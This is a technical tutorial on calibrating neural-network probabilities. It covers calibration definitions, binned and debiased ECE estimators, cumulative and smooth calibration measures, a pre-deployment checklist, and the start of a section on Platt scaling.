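# Calibrated uncertainty for deep neural networks: binning, calibrated regression, ensembles and how to verify them

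## What calibrated uncertainty is and what you need to produce it

A neural network that sorts images or predicts prices usually gives a probability or a probability distribution along with its answer, to express how uncertain the answer is. That uncertainty is *calibrated* when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of all events given a probability of 80% occur. Calibration is a property of a long run of predictions, so a single dry day after a forecast of 80% rain doesn't show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

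The idea comes from meteorology. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from Hallenbeck (1920) that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen forecasts gave a probability between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of them (53%), so these forecasts were a little too low.

Calibration matters mainly because people use predicted probabilities to make decisions. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a missed case, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. If the costs change, the same formula gives the new threshold. This works only if cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be positive 80% of the time. Otherwise, someone has to find a good threshold by trial and error, and repeat the search whenever the costs change.

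### What a network outputs

A classifier with K classes first computes one raw score per class, z₁ to z_K. These scores are the *logits*, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the network's *confidence*. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts it to the probability of one class.

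Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and add up to one. It does not guarantee that they match any frequency. Double the three logits and the prediction stays the same, but the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87. At most one of those two figures can be right for a given group of inputs. (Temperature scaling, a correction that comes up later, consists of choosing this multiplier well.)

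In regression the target is a number, so a probabilistic model outputs a distribution for each input. The usual design, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes, has two output heads on one shared network. One head gives a mean μ and the other a variance σ², and together they define a bell curve. Training minimizes the Gaussian log-likelihood loss, which for one example with true value y is, up to constants,

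log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

The training data don't include correct variances, but the network can learn to predict variance from the loss, which for a given error is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. Where the network tends to make large errors, it can reduce the loss only by widening the predicted distribution. Where it is accurate, a narrow distribution gives a lower loss. Calibration here means that outcomes fall below each predicted quantile at the stated rate, for example below the 90% quantile 90% of the time.

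### Calibration for two classes and for many

Take two classes, labelled Y = 0 and Y = 1, and let f(X) be the probability that the model gives to class 1 for input X. The model is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

A model is calibrated if, for every output value, the share of inputs with that output that belong to class 1 equals the value. For example, 80% of the inputs that receive an output of 0.8 must belong to class 1. A model can be overconfident at some outputs and underconfident at others. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 where it is 0.99.

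With more classes there is a choice of what to check.

- *Top-label calibration* looks only at the predicted class. Among inputs with confidence 0.8, the prediction is right 80% of the time.
- *Classwise calibration* looks at each class separately: P(Y = k | f_k(X)) = f_k(X) for every class k, where f_k(X) is the probability given to class k.
- *Full calibration* looks at the entire vector: P(Y = k | f(X)) = f_k(X) for every k. Among inputs that receive (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the classes occur in the proportions 70, 10 and 20.

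Suppose a model assigns the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to each of ten images, and six of them belong to class 1, one to class 2 and three to class 3. The top-label probability matches the observed frequency of six in ten. The probabilities for classes 2 and 3 are wrong, so classwise and full calibration both fail. Whether this matters depends on how the probabilities are used. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of safety-critical settings, where an unlikely outcome with severe consequences may have to influence the action.

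Full calibration implies the other two. It is tempting to rank classwise above top-label as well, and usually that is harmless, but Silva Filho and colleagues construct an exception out of forty cases in four groups of ten:

| Group | Predicted probabilities | Actual number in classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| B | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| C | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
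| D | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 has a predicted probability of 0.4 in groups B and C, where it occurs 5 + 3 = 8 times in 20, or 40%. The other predicted probabilities for each class also match the observed frequencies. But 0.4 is the *highest* probability in groups A and C, where the predicted class is correct only 4 + 3 = 7 times in 20, or 35%.

Top-label calibration also has a weakness, which Gupta and Ramdas (2021) illustrate in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* with two equally common kinds of patient. The model tells the first kind that they have disease 1 with probability 0.6, and the second kind that they have disease 2 with probability 0.6. The true probabilities are 0.2 and 1.0. These average 0.6, so the model counts as calibrated even though its number is useless to both kinds of patient. Gupta and Ramdas found a similar problem in a ResNet-50,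 a common image classifier. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one particular class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

Gupta and Ramdas's remedy is to condition on the predicted class as well as the confidence, and they reserve the name "top-label calibration" for this stricter property. They and Silva Filho and colleagues use "confidence calibration" for what this report calls top-label calibration. Full calibration is also called joint, canonical or strong calibration. It is the most desirable version but the least practical. Gupta and Ramdas note that achieving or checking it becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes, because hardly any inputs share the same probability vector. The two weaker versions avoid this problem. Kängsepp, Valk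 and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, observe that each reduces to the two-class definition once Y = 1 stands for "the prediction was right" or "the class was k".

### Why calibration is not enough

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Any classifier can be calibrated the same way, by replacing its outputs with the base rate, the overall frequency of each class. A measure of quality therefore has to include something besides calibration.

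Proper scoring rules do this. A scoring rule gives a penalty for each prediction once the outcome is in, and it is *proper* if nobody can lower the expected penalty by stating anything other than the true probability. Not every sensible-looking rule qualifies. Take the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, with a true probability of 0.7. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimize in training, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual class, is proper. So is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared difference is

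q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it vanishes when p = q.

The same algebra splits the score of a whole model. Write C = E[Y | f(X)] for the true frequency among inputs that receive the same output. Then

Brier score = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

The first term is the squared *calibration error*, and its square root is the ℓ2 calibration error. The second term, the *refinement error*, is zero when all cases with the same output have the same outcome, and large when the model gives the same output to cases with different outcomes. With several classes, both terms are sums over the classes.

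Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten cases and three classes. Four cases have predicted probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and actual class frequencies of (0.75, 0.25, 0). The other six have predicted probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and actual frequencies of (0.17, 0.50, 0.33). The squared differences sum to 0.045 for the first group and 0.296 for the second, and weighting these by group size gives a calibration error of 0.195. The refinement error, calculated in the same way, is 0.517. The Brier score is the sum of the two errors, 0.71.

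The base rates in these ten cases are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A model that always predicts them has no calibration error and a refinement error of 0.64, so it beats the original classifier. But the classifier partly separates the cases, and its calibration error can be fixed. Replacing each of its two outputs with the actual class frequencies for that output lowers its score to 0.52, compared with 0.64 for the base-rate model.

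*Post-hoc calibration* tries to do this by leaving the trained network unchanged and passing its outputs through a correcting function. As Berta and colleagues point out in *CalArena*, no function of the outputs can reduce the refinement error. A one-to-one function leaves it unchanged, and a function that merges different outputs can increase it. The base-rate model is the extreme case because it merges all outputs into one.

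### Three sets of data

The score of 0.52 is too favourable because the correction was fitted and tested on the same ten cases. A fair evaluation needs three separate sets of labelled examples: a *training set* to fit the network, a *calibration set* to fit the correction, and a *test set* to measure the result. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 45,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images for these three sets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

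The training set can't also serve as the calibration set because the network has already fitted it. A large network may classify nearly all its training images correctly, so a confidence of 99% looks justified on those images, even though its accuracy on new images may be 75%. A correction fitted to the training images would therefore leave the network's confidence almost unchanged.

The calibration set also can't serve as the test set. A correction flexible enough to memorize the calibration examples will show no error on them, and even a very simple one will look slightly better on them than on new data.

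Labels are scarce, so using more of them to fit the correction leaves fewer for testing it. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, fitted a correction on 20% of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and tested on the rest. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used 10% for fitting. Many people save labels by fitting the correction on the validation set they already used to tune the network's settings, which Guo and colleagues regard as acceptable in practice. The scheme also assumes that all three sets, and the cases the network meets in use, come from the same distribution.

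### Reading a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots observed frequency against predicted probability. A network's outputs are continuous, so hardly any two inputs share one, and the usual solution is to group similar outputs into bins. Here are ten invented rain forecasts in four bins of equal width:

| Bin | Forecasts | Rain? | Mean forecast | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
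| 0 to 0.25 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 | no, yes, no | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.30, 0.40 | no, yes | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.60, 0.70 | yes, no | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | yes, yes, no | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Each bin gives one point (o), with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of cases with rain on the vertical axis. The dots mark the diagonal, where a calibrated forecaster's points would lie.

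```
1.0 |                                        .
0.9 |                                    .
0.8 |                                .
0.7 |                            .         o
0.6 |                        .
0.5 |              o     .     o
0.4 |                .
0.3 |  o         .
0.2 |        .
0.1 |    .
0.0 |.
    +-----------------------------------------
     0         0.25      0.5       0.75      1
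```

The points on the left lie above the diagonal and those on the right lie below it, so the low forecasts were too low and the high ones too high. This pattern is called *overconfidence*, and the reverse is *underconfidence*. The usual estimate of the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the points' average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Here it is 0.23.

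The horizontal position of each point should be the mean forecast in the bin, not the centre of the bin. If the last point were plotted at the bin's centre, 0.875, it would show a gap of 0.21 instead of the real 0.27. The diagram also doesn't show how many cases are behind each point, and with few cases a single outcome can move a point a long way. If it had rained after the forecast of 0.97, the last point would have been at 1.0, above the diagonal. A histogram of the forecasts next to the diagram shows how many cases each bin contains.

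### Why networks are miscalibrated

Since the logarithmic loss is proper, a network that minimized it on unlimited data would be calibrated. Real networks are trained on limited data, often for many passes. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training set correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence, and the extra confidence is not justified on new data. Guo and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, where the share of misclassified test images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training when the test loss was rising. Refinement can therefore keep improving after calibration has started to worsen. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that calibration error and refinement error generally reach their minimum at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise that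 is best for neither.

The 2017 paper is famous for comparing old and new networks. On CIFAR-100, the five-layer LeNet, a 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.85%. The 110-layer ResNet was much more accurate, but it was overconfident and had an ECE of 16.53%. Calibration got worse with greater depth, greater width, batch normalization (a rescaling of the signals between layers) and weaker penalties on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors caused the change.

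Several recent families of image models are both accurate and well calibrated, despite the common claim that modern networks are overconfident. Minderer and colleagues found this when they compared 180 image models from 16 families. The well-calibrated families included the Vision Transformer and BiT, which is itself a kind of ResNet. More pretraining data did not explain the good calibration, and they suspected the architecture instead. After temperature scaling, one BiT model had an ECE of between 0.018 and 0.019 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

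Hekler and colleagues then found that some newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were *under*confident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). On four medical imaging datasets, however, the convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated. Architecture, pretraining and regularization changed together between these generations of models, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

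Models pretrained with a single pass over a large dataset are often roughly calibrated, but Berta and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning, which makes repeated passes over a small dataset, worsened their calibration. You therefore can't reliably tell from a network's age, size or accuracy whether it is overconfident or underconfident, or by how much, so you have to measure its calibration.

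## Measuring how far a classifier is from calibrated

The usual measure of miscalibration is the binned ECE, the weighted average gap in a reliability diagram. To compute it for a classifier:

1. Reduce the problem to two classes, with Y = 1 for a correct prediction (top-label calibration) or for one chosen class (classwise calibration).
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of predictions.
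3. For each bin j, count the test examples m_j, and compute their mean prediction s_j and the share ŷ_j that have Y = 1.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the m test examples:

ECE_B = Σ_j (m_j/m) · |s_j − ŷ_j|

For the ℓ2 version, square the gaps before averaging and take the root at the end.

Kängsepp and colleagues note that people usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins but don't agree on how many to use or where to place them. This choice can change the measured error a lot. The ten rain forecasts in the previous section had a binned ECE of 0.23 with four bins. It rises to 0.37 with ten bins of equal width and to 0.42 with a separate bin for every forecast. With one bin it falls to 0.003, because the mean forecast was 0.497 and it rained half the time.

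Wide bins hide miscalibration, while narrow bins make random variation look like miscalibration. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that an estimate of the expected calibration error (ECE) has to account for both effects.

### How bins hide miscalibration

Suppose a model outputs only 0.62 and 0.68, equally often. When it outputs 0.62 the true frequency is 0.82, and when it outputs 0.68 the true frequency is 0.48. Both outputs are off by 0.20, so the model's true ECE is 0.20. If both outputs fall in the same bin, the mean prediction is 0.65 and the overall frequency is also 0.65, so the measured ECE is 0.

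Binning can only err in this direction, if we leave chance aside for now. Write D = f(X) − E[Y | f(X)] for the gap at each output of the model. Let f_B be the binned model, which replaces every output in a bin with the bin's mean output. The average of D over bin j is the bin's mean output minus its overall frequency of Y = 1, which is the gap of the binned model in that bin. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The function |x|^p is convex for p ≥ 1, so

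|E[D | bin j]|^p ≤ E[|D|^p | bin j]

Averaging both sides over the bins and taking the p-th root gives

CE_p(f_B) ≤ CE_p(f)

where p = 1 is the ECE and p = 2 the ℓ2 error. For the ECE, the two sides are equal if all the gaps within each bin have the same sign. The same argument shows that splitting a bin can never lower the error, so with unlimited data finer bins give a better lower bound.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove this inequality in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. They also show that for any fixed set of bins and any continuous one-to-one model on the interval from 0 to 1, some data distribution gives a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49.

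They then looked for hidden error in VGG16, an image classifier that was 64.3% accurate on ImageNet. They fitted a smooth correction on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to place bins with equal numbers of predictions, and measured the ℓ2 error of the confidence on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as large with finer bins, a statistically significant increase. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

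### How chance inflates the estimate

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts probabilities near 0.5 for 1,000 test examples, which are sorted into 100 bins of ten. The true frequency in each bin is about 0.5, but the observed share of positives varies by chance, with a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5/10 = 0.025. Since the mean prediction is also about 0.5, this variance is the expected squared gap between the observed share and the mean prediction. The estimated ℓ2 error is therefore about √0.025 ≈ 0.16, and the binned ECE is about 0.12, although the true error is zero.

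If the number of bins grows in proportion to the test set, collecting more data won't bring the expected estimate of calibration error down to zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* that when the number of examples per bin stays bounded, the estimate has a "noise floor", a positive number that its expected value always stays above.

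The noise can also give a miscalibrated model a better score than a calibrated one. Suppose a second model answers 0.55 for every input in the coin-toss example. It is miscalibrated by 0.05, but all its predictions fall into a single bin, where the noise nearly averages out. Its binned ECE is therefore about 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the perfectly calibrated model. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), all earlier calibration measures could give a miscalibrated predictor a lower expected error than one that reported the true probabilities. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proposes a squared form of the binned error that removes the incentive to misreport probabilities, as long as the bins don't depend on the outcomes.

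### Subtracting the noise

For squared errors, the noise can be estimated and subtracted. Take a bin with m_j examples, where the model outputs s_j and the true frequency is c_j. The observed share ŷ_j equals c_j on average and has variance c_j(1 − c_j)/m_j, so

E[(s_j − ŷ_j)²] = (s_j − c_j)² + c_j(1 − c_j)/m_j

The last term is the noise. We don't know c_j, and using ŷ_j in its place gives a value that is slightly too small on average:

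E[ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j)] = c_j(1 − c_j) · (m_j − 1)/m_j

Dividing ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j) by m_j − 1 instead of m_j makes up for this exactly. The *debiased estimator* of the squared calibration error is therefore

Σ_j (m_j/m) · [(s_j − ŷ_j)² − ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j)/(m_j − 1)]

Without the subtracted term it is the *plugin estimator*. The debiased version comes from meteorology. It needs at least two examples in every bin.

In the coin-toss example, ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j) averages 0.225, so the correction subtracts 0.225/9 = 0.025 on average, which cancels the noise. The estimate is now zero on average, but it varies between test sets with a standard deviation of about 0.004. People usually replace a negative estimate with zero before taking the square root. An ℓ2 error of 0.06 has a square of about 0.004, which is only about one standard deviation, so 1,000 examples in 100 bins are too few to distinguish it reliably from perfect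 calibration.

Kumar and colleagues worked out how many test examples each estimator needs to get the squared error E² right to within 50%, with high probability:

| Estimator | Test examples needed, up to constants and logarithms | With B = 100 and E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin | B/E² | 40,000 |
| Debiased | √B/E² | 4,000 |

A rough argument explains both rows. Each bin adds positive noise of order 1/m to the plugin estimate, so B bins add about B/m, which has to be small compared with E². After the subtraction, the bins' errors are as likely to be negative as positive and partly cancel, so their total is only about √B/m.

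Both results require well-balanced bins, meaning that the model produces each of its B outputs with probability at least 1/(2B). Bins with equal numbers of examples meet this requirement with high probability if the size of the sample used to place them is a large enough multiple of B log B. Equal-width bins often fail it because many networks give most inputs a confidence close to 1, which leaves the lower bins nearly empty.

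On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated and binned a network's outputs using 3,000 images, and treated the calibration error on the other 7,000 as the true value. They then drew smaller samples from the 7,000 a thousand times and computed both estimates on each sample. The debiased estimate was much closer to the true value, especially with small samples or 100 bins per class. They also propose a correction for the ECE itself, which worked well in their experiments but has no proven guarantee.

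Subtracting the noise doesn't correct the underestimate caused by wide bins. The sample sizes above hold for a model that outputs only B different values. If the model's outputs are continuous, the debiased estimator measures the calibration error of its binned version, which may be much smaller than the error of the original model.

The noise also matters when you use finer bins to look for hidden error, as in the ImageNet test. For a calibrated model with 64.3% accuracy, 100 bins and 25,000 images, noise alone can produce a plugin estimate of up to 0.03. Anyone repeating the test should subtract the noise's contribution before concluding that finer bins have revealed hidden error.

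There are also rules for choosing the number of bins. Kängsepp and colleagues show that computing a binned ECE amounts to fitting a curve to the test set, with one piece of slope 1 per bin, and they therefore choose the number of bins by cross-validation. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which increases the number of bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. These rules make the choice less arbitrary, but a bin can still contain opposite errors.

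### Validity plots

A low average calibration error can hide large errors in a few bins. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) introduced the *validity plot* to show how the errors are distributed. For each tolerance ε on the horizontal axis, it shows the share of test examples in bins whose error is at most ε.

In one of their examples, the model outputs 0.2 for 90% of inputs, where the true frequency is 0.3, and 0.8 for the other 10%, where the true frequency is 0.6. The curve stays at 0 until ε = 0.1, where it jumps to 0.9, and then jumps to 1 at ε = 0.2. The area under it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.89. One minus this area always equals the ECE, which is 0.11 here.

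In another of their plots, with ten bins, the ECE was about 0.023. Nine bins had gaps below 0.04, but the last had a gap of 0.071. The plot doesn't show which predictions are wrong or whether they are too high or too low, so you also need a reliability diagram. The plot also uses the same estimated gaps as the binned ECE, so it has the same two errors.

### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins altogether. Sort the test examples by their predictions, from f₁ (the lowest) to f_m, and add up the differences between outcome and prediction:

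C_k = (1/m) · Σ_{i ≤ k} (Y_i − f_i)

The graph of C_k against k/m rises where the predictions are too low and falls where they are too high, and its slope is the size of the miscalibration. The *Kuiper measure* is the graph's highest value minus its lowest, counting the starting point C₀ = 0. It equals the largest total miscalibration, in absolute value, over any range of predictions.

For the model that outputs 0.62 and 0.68, the graph rises by 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 over the first half of the examples and falls back to zero over the second half, apart from noise. The Kuiper measure is 0.10, while the single bin showed no error.

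Chance affects the Kuiper measure much less than the binned ℓ2 error. If the model is calibrated, the final value C_m has variance Σ f_i(1 − f_i)/m², which is at most 1/(4m). In large samples the Kuiper measure averages about 1.6 times the standard deviation of C_m. For the 1,000 coin tosses this average is 0.025, compared with 0.16 for the binned ℓ2 error. The distribution of the ratio between the Kuiper measure and this standard deviation is also known, so we can compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is perfectly calibrated. With enough data the test detects any fixed miscalibration.

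Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues illustrated the difference with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet's training images. The binned errors varied greatly with the number of bins for each of the individual classes they examined, which had about 1,300 images each, but were fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins for all 1.28 million images.

However, a small Kuiper value doesn't guarantee a small ECE. Suppose a model's outputs form 100 equally common groups that are alternately 0.20 too high and 0.20 too low. The ECE is 0.20, but successive errors cancel, so the Kuiper measure is only 0.002. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, also object that the test takes zero calibration error as its hypothesis. It can detect miscalibration, but it isn't designed to compare two miscalibrated models.

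### Distance from calibration and smooth ECE

The ECE can jump when a model's outputs barely change, and more data can't solve this problem. Suppose two inputs are equally common, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the outputs change to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because each output now corresponds to a single label. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* and add that with equal-width bins, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both outputs in the middle bin and gives an error of 0, while an even number separates them and gives almost 0.5. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) have since completely characterized the ECE's discontinuities in *How Flawed Is ECE?*.

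Błasiok and colleagues propose a different target. The *distance from calibration* is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = min over calibrated g of E|f(X) − g(X)|

In the example it is at most 0.001. It never exceeds the ECE.

Computing the distance from calibration exactly would require knowing which inputs the predictions belong to, but calibration measures normally use only predictions and labels. Błasiok and colleagues prove that these alone determine the distance only up to a square, so a classifier at a distance of order a² can look identical to one at a distance of order a. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) restates the matching result that the ambiguity is never worse than this. For people who want to keep their bins, Błasiok and colleagues suggest adding the width of the widest bin to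 the binned ECE, which gives an upper bound on the distance, apart from sampling noise. With 15 equal-width bins, this adds 0.067.

*Smooth ECE* replaces the bins with a moving average. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, take the differences Y − f(X) and average them around each point t between 0 and 1, with weights from a bell curve K_σ of width σ that they reflect at the ends of the interval:

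smECE_σ = ∫ |E[K_σ(t, f(X)) · (Y − f(X))]| dt

A wider curve lets more errors cancel, so the value falls as σ grows. The method uses the width at which smECE_σ equals σ, so the user has nothing to tune. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that a binary search finds this width quickly. If the result is s, the distance from calibration is between s²/2 and 2s, apart from sampling noise. The accompanying software package, relplot, also draws a smoothed reliability diagram and adds bootstrap intervals, which show how much the result varies when you resample the test set.

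A small distance from calibration is a weaker property than a small ECE. The model that outputs 0.62 and 0.68 would be perfectly calibrated if it always output 0.65, so its distance is at most 0.03. Its smooth ECE is about 0.07. But when it outputs 0.68, the true frequency is 0.48. A small smooth ECE shows that a small change to the predictions would make them calibrated, but the current predictions may still be far from the true frequencies.

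### Measuring the error by trying to correct it

The best possible correction lowers a model's Brier score by exactly the squared calibration error, the first term of the split in the previous section. *Variational estimators* therefore fit a correction ĝ on part of the test set, measure the improvement on the rest, and rotate the parts so that every example is used for evaluation once. No fitted correction can beat the best one, so on average the estimate is never above the true squared calibration error.

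Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, extend the method to the ECE. With two classes, their estimate is the average over held-out examples of

sign(ĝ(f(X)) − f(X)) · (Y − f(X))

The correction only has to move each output in the right direction, not by the right amount. An output moved towards the true frequency contributes its full gap on average, while the gap is subtracted if the output is moved the wrong way. For the two-output model, any correction that raises 0.62 and lowers 0.68 gives an expected value of 0.20, the true error. In the binary case, the method can also split the ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts.

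To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers with a known calibration error. They took 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data and fitted a separate model to estimate how often each class occurs at each output. They then treated these estimates as the truth and drew new labels from them. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same points overestimated the binary ECE in 69% to 98% of cases, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. In the median case, the default V-ECE was 84% of the true binary ECE.

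It was about as accurate there as simple binning with 15 bins holding equal numbers of examples. For the squared binary error, it beat the debiased estimator but recovered only 37% of the true value in the median case. Its clearest advantage was in multiclass problems, where it can use the whole probability vector and was the most accurate of the five estimators tested. Many of the binary classifiers were well calibrated, with a median ECE of 0.012, so these results may not hold for badly calibrated networks.

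A variational estimate clearly above zero is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low estimate may only mean that the fitted correction was poor.

### Upper bounds for continuous outputs

Certifying that a model is calibrated requires an upper bound on its calibration error, and nobody can compute one for continuous outputs without making assumptions. Ciosek and colleagues cite a proof that even assuming a continuous relationship between output and true frequency isn't enough, because the relationship can still oscillate too finely to detect from any sample.

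They offer two solutions. If the true frequency never falls as the output rises, fitting a step function to the data gives a bound on the calibration error. Otherwise, you can add a little random noise to the model's outputs, which guarantees a smooth relationship between output and true frequency. On two text tasks and one image task, noise with a width of about 0.016 barely reduced the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones.

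Both bounds hold for any sample size, but even the better method, which adds noise, needs about ten million examples to bound the ECE to within 0.01 or 0.02. The ordinary binned ECE was very competitive on three of four artificial problems. On the fourth, its error stayed large regardless of the amount of data, and a user with real data wouldn't know which case applied.

A model with few distinct outputs is much easier to certify. Suppose it has B = 10 and the test set contains 1,000 examples of each output. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives a margin of

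√(ln(2B/0.05)/(2 · 1,000)) = 0.055

With 95% confidence, all ten true frequencies lie within 0.055 of the observed ones. So if no observed gap exceeds 0.02, the ECE is at most 0.075. Reducing the margin from 0.055 to 0.02 takes about 75,000 examples in total.

### A check before deployment

1. Before looking at the test set, decide which probabilities matter (the confidence, or the probability of each class) and how large an error the decisions can tolerate.
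2. Decide whether you need a certificate or only a search for problems. For a certificate, make the deployed model output a small number of values, for example by fitting a smooth correction and then binning it. Place the bins using calibration data, with equal numbers of examples in each.
3. Choose the size of the test set. The debiased estimator needs several times √B/E² examples, where E is the tolerated error. A certificate needs enough examples per output to make the Hoeffding margin smaller than E.
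4. Compute the debiased ℓ2 error and the gap for each output. Issue the certificate only if the largest gap plus the margin is below the tolerance.
5. If the outputs are continuous, compute the debiased error for several numbers of bins, along with the Kuiper p-value and the smooth ECE. With many classes, add V-ECE. If all of them are low, you can report that you found no miscalibration, but you can't state an upper limit on the ECE.
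6. Find out how much of each result could be chance. Replace every test label with a random one drawn from the model's own probabilities, compute the measure again, and repeat this 1,000 times. These are the values that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on the same inputs. If the real value is higher than 95% of them, treat the model as miscalibrated.
7. Draw a reliability diagram with the number of examples in each bin, and repeat the check for each predicted class that has enough examples, since opposite errors in two classes can cancel.
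8. Report the Brier score next to the calibration error, because a model that always predicts the base rate would pass every step above.
9. If the model fails and you change the correction, use new test examples for the next check, because the old ones have now influenced the correction.

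## Correcting scores with a smooth function

A *scaling method* corrects a trained network by passing its outputs through a smooth function with adjustable parameters. The fitting procedure is always the same:

1. Freeze the network, run it on the n calibration examples, and store each example's logits z_i and correct class y_i.
2. Choose a family of functions g_θ, where θ stands for the parameters.
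3. Find the θ that minimizes the average logarithmic loss, −(1/n) · Σ_i log g_θ(z_i)[y_i], where g_θ(z_i)[y_i] is the corrected probability of the correct class.
4. Pass every later output through g_θ.

For the functions below, the loss can be written to be convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Silva Filho and colleagues describe an older alternative for when labels are too scarce for a separate calibration set. It splits the training data into three parts, trains a model on two, and fits the correction on the third. This is repeated so that each part is used once for the correction, and the corrected probabilities from the three models are averaged. The method requires training three models instead of one, which takes a lot of compute when the network is large.

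### Platt scaling

John Platt devised the best-known scaling method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores are distances from a decision boundary. *Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression to the score z:

p = sigmoid(a·z + b)

The slope a makes all predictions more or less extreme, and b shifts them towards one class. If a is positive, cases with higher scores keep higher probabilities. The predicted class can still change, because b moves the score at which the probability crosses 0.5.

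Platt scaling leaves a network's probabilities unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0. But the version in the widely used software library scikit-learn applies the formula to probabilities instead of logits, as Berta and colleagues note in *CalArena*. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that no choice of a and b then reproduces the input, so the correction can make an already calibrated model worse. The closest match around 0.5 is a = 4 and b = −2, which turns 0 into 0.12 and 1 into 0.88.

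Platt scaling has exactly the right shape if the logits of each class follow a bell curve and the two curves have the same variance s². With means m₁ and m₀, Bayes' theorem gives the true log-odds of class 1 as

(m₁ − m₀)/s² · z + constant

Suppose the classes are equally common and their logits have means of 4 and −4 and a standard deviation of 4. The slope is then 8/16 = 0.5 and the constant is zero. The network converts a logit of 4 to a probability of 98%, but the correct probability is 88%.

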